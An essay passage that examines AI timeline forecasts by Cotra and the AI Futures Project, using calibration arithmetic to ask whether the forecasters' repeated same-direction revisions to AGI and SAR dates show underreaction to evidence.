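By mid-August AI had managed about three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and a Pokémon video game. It had arguably managed one of the harder ones, a publishable mathematics paper, although people doubted it could write up its own proofs well enough. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

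She did not raise her probability of an extreme outcome in proportion, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, and those are disproportionately easy for AI. Quick success at them is therefore weaker evidence about research that has no clear endpoint. The AI Futures Project's benchmark-based forecasts have the same problem.

A model can also fail before its main date arrives. If a rival model would have given a 30% chance to the speed-up that METR seemed to find, the finding favours the rival by more than 7 to 1 over Kokotajlo's August distribution, which gave it at most 4%. This is stronger evidence about the model than a quiet 2027 would be, and it came within three months because the model had made a measurable near-term prediction. If METR is right, the model erred on the side of caution.

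### Do large swings mean poor calibration?

Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2035 within seven months, and his median for SAR later moved about three years earlier in a single update. Shifts in a median exaggerate the change in belief, which is easier to understand as a change in the probability of arrival by a fixed date. In his August forecast, Lifland gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, so he probably gave it about a 20% chance before 2028, and a SAR somewhat less. His probability of a SAR before 2028 has therefore risen from perhaps 15% to over 50%, which is still a large revision.

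Probability theory sets a limit on how much a calibrated forecaster should move. If she starts at probability p and keeps updating until she knows the answer, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to

p × (1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster's probability of a SAR before 2028 starts at 40%, falls to 20%, recovers to 30% and jumps to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they rise and fall much as Kokotajlo's forecasts have. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, which add up to 0.14, and on average another 0.24 will follow before the question is settled. That makes 0.38, more than the 0.24 expected at the start. A single history can easily exceed the average by this much, so the test would be informative only over many questions.

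The direction of a forecaster's changes is more revealing than their size. A calibrated forecaster's next change should be unpredictable, because if she could foresee it, she should make it now. The history of AGI medians published by the AI Futures Project fails this test in places. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each of Lifland's five changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16.

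Then both forecasters moved their dates later several times in a row during 2025, and both have moved them earlier since. Forecasts should move later as time passes without the milestone, which explains a little of the 2025 shift but makes the long runs of moves to earlier dates more suspicious. The pattern suggests that they tended to react too little to each new piece of evidence and had to keep correcting in the same direction. Lifland says he was cautious early on partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines, and discounted their views.

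By that standard, the jump of November 2026 could be an improvement on earlier habits, since a full reaction to METR's findings would leave no further change to predict. It could also be an overreaction to one heavily redacted report. Anthropic's promised analysis offers an early check. If the forecasters already expect it to move their dates earlier again, the November jump was too small, and if they expect it to move them later, the jump was too large.
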